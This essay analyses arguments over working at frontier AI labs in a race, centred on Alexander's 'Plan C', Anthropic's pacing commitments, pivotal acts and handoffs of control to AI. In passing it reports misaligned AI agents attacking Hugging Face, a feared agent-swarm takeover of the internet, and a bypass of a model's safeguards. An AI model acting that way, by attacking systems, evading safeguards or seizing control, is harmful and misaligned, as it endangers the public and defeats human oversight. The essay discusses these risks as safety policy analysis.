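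In most of Alexander's comparisons, the winner still has a livable world. Pace seems to think this is their main fault, since in his replacements the well-meaning side is building something that can kill everyone. Even with that danger, it can matter which side wins. If one company has a 45% chance of causing a takeover and its rival a 75% chance, the difference is very important, but if the figures are 95% and 96%, helping the first company achieves almost nothing. Greenblatt's estimates for Plans D and E are close to the first pair, and Soares would expect something closer to the second.

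The race also differs from an election because an engineer who helps the better AI company usually makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, whereas a vote for the better candidate does not bring election day forward. The company's competitors may then speed up to match. Mowshowitz counts this lost time among the main reasons to object to racing. The comparison with Twitter fits alignment researchers better than capability researchers, because they cause less of this harm.

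The comparison with Ukraine depends on who started the contest. A country under attack has no peaceful option except surrender, and it did not build its army to get ahead of the invader. Frontier AI companies chose to enter the race, some because they expected to be more careful than the others. But an employee deciding what to do in 2026 cannot undo that choice. She may think her company should never have existed and still believe that closing it now would leave the field to worse companies.

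Nuclear disarmament is a poor match for what Irving proposes. A country that disarms gives up the weapons it has, whereas a company that pauses keeps its existing models and continues to sell access to them. A freeze on building new warheads would be closer, because it leaves the country weaker than it might have been but not defenseless, and the country can end the freeze if its enemy keeps building. Alexander's analogy is effective against the permanent stop in his definition of SURA, but it mostly doesn't apply to the conditional pause.

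Pace's militia analogy is also incomplete, because the Mexican government in his story breaks up the first militia before it decides what to do about the second. Plan C is for a future in which no authority has stopped the reckless companies. Alexander could agree that the government should arrest both groups, because his first choice is a government that restrains every company. He would ask what happens if the government is too weak to stop the first militia and an armed cartel is about to take the capital.

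In that version, some citizens would reasonably join the second militia. They would still have to ask whether its leaders would hand power back afterwards, which resembles the question about Plan C's halt at the brink. They would also have to ask whether a third group was now arming to get ahead of them, which resembles Buterin's worry about what happens when everyone who thinks well of themselves acts on the same plan.

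Pace's cases about the two platforms and the two companies are better tests of Plan C because they put the reader in the position Alexander cares about, that of a person who can join, stay or leave but cannot stop anyone else. The doomsday company is the harder case for Alexander because it describes its advantage as having slightly better people who are "slightly smarter about safety". A defender of Plan C has to believe that the difference is larger than that and will last until the company faces the decision in which it has the most to lose.

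### What the charge of normalizing adds

Most of these objections do not depend on Alexander's essay having changed anyone's idea of acceptable conduct. Even if no one had read it, Buterin would still think Plan C is a bad rule for everyone to follow, Irving would still prefer a conditional pause, and Pace would still condemn the second militia.

Disagreement about alignment explains much of the remaining dispute. Decker thinks companies can control much of the risk by paying for monitoring and delay. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Mowshowitz is uncertain enough to want both plans. People with such different expectations could agree about norms and still give opposite advice, as with the earlier formula for when publishing does net harm.

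Others object that taking part is wrong in itself. Mowshowitz says he does not generally judge acts by fixed moral rules, but racing to build something that might kill everyone seems to him to violate one. Nate Soares is more hesitant in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether a person may build such a technology because others would build it less safely, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". By that standard, an employee could follow Plan C only if she also worked hard to make it unnecessary.

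If building superintelligence under these conditions is simply wrong, Alexander's essay recommends wrongdoing, and it hardly matters whether the essay also makes it more common. The claim about norms matters most to someone who thinks taking part is sometimes permissible and fears that people will also do it when it isn't.

Alexander's own argument gives that person some support. He objects to SURA because he expects that public calls to stop will lead careful people to leave the companies where Plan C would need them. He can't consistently hold that such calls influence these people but that a well-known writer's defence of staying does not. The influence need not be equally strong in both directions. An argument for staying meets less resistance, because quitting means losing a job while staying requires no new sacrifice.

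His remarks about a consensus also suggest that the essay could normalize staying at a careless company. An employee who privately agreed with Plan C, but thought everyone she respected wanted her to resign, would learn from the essay that at least one person she respected did not. That may be a good thing if she works on alignment and was about to leave only out of embarrassment, because the essay may have kept her where she could reduce the risk. But if she trains larger models, it may have removed one of the few pressures on her to stop.

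Buterin's account of cause and effect fits the normalization claim less well than his comparison with the nationalist post does. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook, which seeks terms nearly everyone could accept, to a "small-coalition" one, which wants a trusted few to win. He calls this shift in norms "upstream" of both the crude and the refined arguments for acceleration, which would make Plan C one of its results. The essay could still reinforce the shift, but most of the shift would remain without it.

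Coxon's warning appeared on screens more than 170 million times, so Alexander's long essay on LessWrong is unlikely to have done more to shape public opinion of the race. But his readers include an unusual number of people who work at frontier companies or might apply to them. If his essay normalized anything, it was probably working at those companies. Nobody has measured whether applications or resignations changed after he published it.

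A defender of Plan C could lower that risk by specifying when staying is no longer justified. For example, an employee might stay only while her company has published the conditions under which it will halt, and leave if it meets those conditions without halting. Without such a limit, the advice to stay in case the fallback is needed could apply indefinitely, because there is nearly always a competitor who seems worse.

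## Anthropic's strategy and the credibility that safety plans give developers

Critics accuse Anthropic more often than any other company of turning safety researchers' trust into an advantage in the race. Anthropic clearly benefits from its reputation for safety. The argument about contingency plans makes the narrower claim that part of this reputation comes from outsiders whose plans assume a careful developer is in the lead, and that this helps Anthropic continue developing AI. The company also has its own reasons for continuing, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in two essays in late 2026.

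### Amodei's middle way

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described Anthropic's approach as a "middle way". He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would therefore try to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety, which he called a race to the top.

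Two developments had persuaded him that careful building now required slower building. AI had begun to speed up the creation of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
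2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls this pacing, and he specified that it does not mean halting model training. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because, he explained, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Alexander makes a similar assumption in Plan C when he saves the lead for the last moment.

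In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) judged stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

He also said that in the race to the top, Anthropic sets an example that other companies follow because they compete for recruits, customers and good press. He denied that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admitted that setting an example works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. According to a footnote, it still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully.

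Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes from this admission that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one to the top and one to superintelligence. The first race might justify the second if the top were high enough, but he thinks Anthropic's is "woefully inadequate". Amodei's footnote seems to weaken that justification further, because if Anthropic can improve its rivals' conduct from second place, only the extra influence it gains by being first can justify the extra speed. Amodei answers that the company has made many mistakes but that its record validates the overall strategy.

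### What the commitments would delay

Anthropic announced two delays along with the second essay. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one, and it describes this wait as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it.

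Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Who would be bound | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Anthropic | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps to build the next | Anthropic | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
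| 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 | All frontier developers, if it became law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The six weeks shrink to a delay of a few days largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer than estimated. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model, but that estimate depends on Anthropic continuing the practice throughout the period of fastest progress, and so far the company has promised only an experiment.

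The AI Futures Project called the essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with Amodei about how much time is enough. He hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal, while they think many years are needed, even with AIs helping with the research. Because he rarely mentions other countries, they infer that he expects a domestic slowdown to be nearly enough, though they note that he never says so.

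They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would have the government block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards, which is how the early scaling policies worked. The AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap does not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, a question on which Anthropic's own tests had given ambiguous results.

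This exchange counts somewhat against the claim that contingency planners give developers credibility. Someone who hears of a six-week delay will probably assume the world has gained about six weeks. People who wrote *AI 2040* corrected that impression one day after the essay appeared, and they could do so because they had already modelled slowdowns in detail.

### Plans that outsiders attribute to the company

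CA23 doesn't accept Amodei's description of his company. It infers from Anthropic's actions that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AIs improve themselves the rest of the way and "gamble on a pivotal act". A pivotal act is a single use of very powerful AI that ends the danger from everyone else's, for instance by preventing other developers from building it. The inferred strategy is roughly Plan C with a more aggressive ending.

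Before attacking this strategy, CA23 lists six points in its favour:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few fully laid-out plans for achieving it.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best one available.
- People today are not especially moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to want power.
- Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary, visible ways.
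- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's conduct alone whether CA23 or Amodei is right, because the company would behave in nearly the same way under both accounts until it had a large enough lead to slow down. A company racing to finish first would also hire the best researchers, release strong models and publish safety work. The November delays are weak evidence for Amodei's account, because a company following CA23's strategy could easily accept losing two or three days. A long delay while rivals were close behind would be better evidence.

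CA23's first point shows how a plan could give a company credibility without anyone intending it. Anthropic gets credit for having a complete plan, but CA23 had to reconstruct that plan, and Anthropic's chief executive disowns its central idea. Writers like Greenblatt and Alexander had already described a leader that uses up its lead, so an observer can easily fit Anthropic's behaviour to that pattern and see a strategy where there may only be a series of commercial and safety decisions. CA23 itself is unlikely to make readers trust Anthropic more, since most of it explains why the strategy is deeply flawed.

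Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the leading companies have a plan for the last stage. He asks how much their intentions differ from letting their own AIs take over the world for good reasons. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want to hand control to AI, but that these leaders have nothing better to offer and talk vaguely about democracy, hoping wiser AIs will help find an answer.

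The leaders reject the label. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the idea, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz praised Barak's post but pointed out that it depends on limiting the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do. Amodei also denied wanting to surrender human control, and Mowshowitz confirmed that this matches Amodei's public statements.

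If Mowshowitz is right, outsiders' plans could help developers even without endorsing them. A company that can't say what it would do at the brink looks reckless. Once respected researchers have written about controlled handoffs to AI and using a lead over competitors for safety work, the same company can appear to be following an established plan. Greenblatt warned that the handoff in Plan C may be "janky", but a named plan may reassure people who never read the warning.

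### Recruits

Anthropic's reputation has its best-documented effect on recruitment. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few such messages those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it".

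Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and Mowshowitz suspects that some of the messages are misleading. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a safety practice whatever the real reason for joining, which leads rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The result may still be good, since the rivals adopt the practice anyway. But if so, fewer people joined for safety than say they did. Money may have been a motive for some, since Fore reports that the company's share offering made hundreds of people millionaires.

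*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is a more personal account, reconstructed from memory. Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI when an Anthropic co-founder invited him for a chat. Vendrov said the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that he spoke to them regularly. He added, "They trust me." Vendrov thinks in retrospect that this was when he decided to join Anthropic.

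Here, officials' trust in Anthropic, or at least a claim to it, became a reason for a recruit to choose the company. But that trust came from a co-founder's private contacts, and the conversation took place before Anthropic had a scaling policy. Alexander's Plan C could add to such trust, but it also gives recruits a basis for insisting that the company actually use up its lead when the time comes.

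### Officials

Anthropic's credibility in Washington did not keep the US government from restricting its models in June 2026. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the company had withheld a model called Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public, and two months later released Fable, a version with safeguards. The government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic argued that the technique revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, while White House officials suggested that the company's leaders were being careless about national security.

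Anthropic's reputation for caution may have made the order more likely, because the company had publicly warned about the dangers of the underlying model. Thompson expected such a conflict whatever the merits of this case. He thinks Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license" to favour its business aggressively and to challenge the government. If he is right, the reassurance that matters most comes from inside the company and would remain even if there were no outside contingency plans.

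Officials still listen to Anthropic about legislation. In October, a draft of the company's own bill leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. This is the kind of undemanding law Campos had feared companies would seek. But a month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators for the whole industry, so the company's example seems to have helped bring more scrutiny in that area.

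### Investors and the share offering

Investors reacted well to the November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, after dipping below their offering price of $83 the week before. Investors may value caution, for instance because it makes a disaster or a government order less likely. They may also have been relieved that the delay was so short. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but it suggests that the announcement did little to hurt Anthropic's standing with its shareholders.

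Cynics have long suspected that the warnings are good for business, and Thompson sympathizes with those who dismiss them as scaremongering for marketing. In *Anthropic wants to hit the brakes while stepping on the accelerator*, Potarazu (2026) noted in June that Anthropic was accelerating its own growth while warning that AI might outpace human oversight. A more specific charge is that the company talked about a global pause that month to help its coming share offering.

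Anthropic published a report, "When AI builds itself", on 4 June. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes it as a warning that an AI able to evade human control entirely might be two years away. According to the Council, Anthropic urged rivals and partners to build a multilateral system of AI arms control. Such a system could include a pause but need not, and by September Amodei was explicitly distinguishing pacing AI development from halting it.

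The timing fits the charge, since the offering documents became public in October. It also fits a sincere warning, because Anthropic's stated reason, AI's growing role in building AI, was getting stronger over the same months. If the warnings had served only to sell the shares, Anthropic would have had less reason to continue them once the shares were trading. But after trading began, Amodei called for a legal speed limit and delayed a training run. This counts against the idea that the warnings were just preparation for the sale, though it doesn't prove that commerce played no part, since a listed company still cares about its share price. Neither the charge nor the case against it involves anyone's contingency plan.

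### The press

The press covers Anthropic heavily but doesn't trust it uncritically. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were attacking what they saw as a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz thought this framing was at best uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write code has already ceded some decisions.

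Anthropic also tries to manage how the press treats its critics. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. Amodei insisted that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon contradicted him almost immediately. A company's credibility on safety evidently depends a lot on what its current and former staff are willing to say in public.

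### The citation the claim needs

Contingency plans can give developers credibility only if somebody connects the two. The clearest evidence would be an executive who answered a call to stop by citing an outsider's plan for making a race safer. Amodei does not cite such a plan in his case against stopping, and he could have made all the same arguments if Greenblatt and Alexander had never written about Plan C.

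The closest case is from 2023, when Anthropic adopted a scaling policy based on METR's idea. Leahy and Alfour say Amodei used the policy to make a moratorium look extreme. But METR wrote its proposal for companies to adopt, unlike an essay about what a few employees might do at a careless firm. In the more recent disputes over the Redwood posts, *AI 2040* and Plan C, the critics don't identify any developer that cited one of these plans as a reason to continue, so the strongest form of their claim remains undocumented. Executives could still mention such plans privately to investors or officials, and the plans could influence recruits who never cite them.

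### Joining without endorsing

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher and safety researcher Joe Carlsmith explains that he was joining Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its AI, Claude, should behave. He acknowledges that safety researchers who work for AI companies may signal more approval than they feel, and so promote "wrongful amounts of trust". He wrote the post partly to make clear how much he actually approved of the company.

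Carlsmith's approval was limited. He put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in that destruction. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, or that the technology's benefits justified the present risk. The only viable justification he saw for trying was that somebody else might build it anyway. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any of these companies to do what they were doing.

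He joined because he expected Anthropic to do useful things that only a frontier developer can do, and because he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also admitted that Anthropic might already employ too large a share of the people working on AI safety, which could make them think alike and hesitate to criticize the company, and that by joining he was adding to the problem.

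Carlsmith did not want to undo all the trust that his move to Anthropic might create. He was more comfortable there than he would have been at some competitors, and he thought people could fairly infer that. CA23 also rates Anthropic's models above OpenAI's. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. Anthropic's credibility is deserved as long as it remains a comparison with other developers. It does harm when a recruit or legislator hears that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and concludes that it is safe enough to continue.

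### The case for restraint from inside the company

Carlsmith kept the right to publish without Anthropic's approval on anything except his own work there, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He used that right in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) to argue for "building the brakes", by which he meant that governments and companies should gain the ability to slow or stop AI development when safety requires it. He argued that people who admit survival might depend on slowing down, but oppose any attempt to do it, have a plan for those situations, which is to die.

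He also had doubts about the forms of restraint that one company can manage alone. Like Buterin, he saw that a developer may have little lead to give up if everyone has been racing to get one. A developer that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results, but the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before. He was more optimistic about domestic regulation that would require a neutral third party to certify a company's safety case before the company could proceed. He thought international agreements would be much harder, because governments can count chips but can't easily monitor research on better algorithms, and because strict enforcement could concentrate power.

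Carlsmith nevertheless rejects the idea that states must race. He imagines a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if a rival builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly. There is a strong argument for rushing if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. This is the assurance game described earlier, and he likewise warns that expecting a race can bring one about.

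His figures can also show how the decision to race depends on a country's opinion of its rival. Suppose a future led by your own country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth *v*, extinction is worth 0, and mutual restraint leads to something halfway between the two futures. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so restraint is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11. An official who thinks a future led by China would be at least a fifth as good as one led by the US should therefore hold back if China does, while one who thinks it would be worthless should race whatever China does.

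Anthropic's public statements affect both sides of this calculation. Its warnings about losing control are reasons for restraint. But its *2028 AI leadership* argues that the countries that build the most capable systems first will shape the rules for using them, and that the transition is less likely to go well if authoritarian regimes lead. That may be true, but a reader it persuades will have a lower *v* and less reason to hold back. Amodei's judgment that a pause is infeasible could weaken restraint further, because officials who believe it will expect others to race. They are likely to give it far more weight than a forecast in a blog post about Plan D, because he heads a leading developer.

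### What the slowdown pledges suggest

Defenders of Anthropic have argued that if a company left the race, the others would hardly mind. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that too many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down. They would think it was "awesome" if Anthropic withdrew, because their chances of winning would improve and they could recruit people who want to be at the frontier. He argued that a company that stays can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt and test rules that regulators could later impose.

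The events of September 2026 only partly fit Karnofsky's description of the industry. The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* reports that Amodei's call to slow down drew similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta subtly disagreed. Rivals who would celebrate Anthropic's departure may still support a slowdown that applies to everyone, because none of them would lose their place. This is some evidence for the race to the top, and it suggests that a proposal to slow together may be better received than Karnofsky's description implies.

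It's weaker evidence that years of talk about safety had tempered the race. Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and the same events could have moved his rivals without him. The pledges can also be read as a way to continue development, since he paired each call to slow down with an argument against stopping. Advocates of a halt had the same complaint about the scaling policies.

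Lifland notes that his group had written about waiting periods, sometimes calling them deployment lags, before Anthropic adopted one. He doesn't claim that Amodei got the idea from them. If their work did influence Anthropic, an outside proposal led a frontier developer to accept a limit on its own speed, though the 14 days it accepted are less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require.
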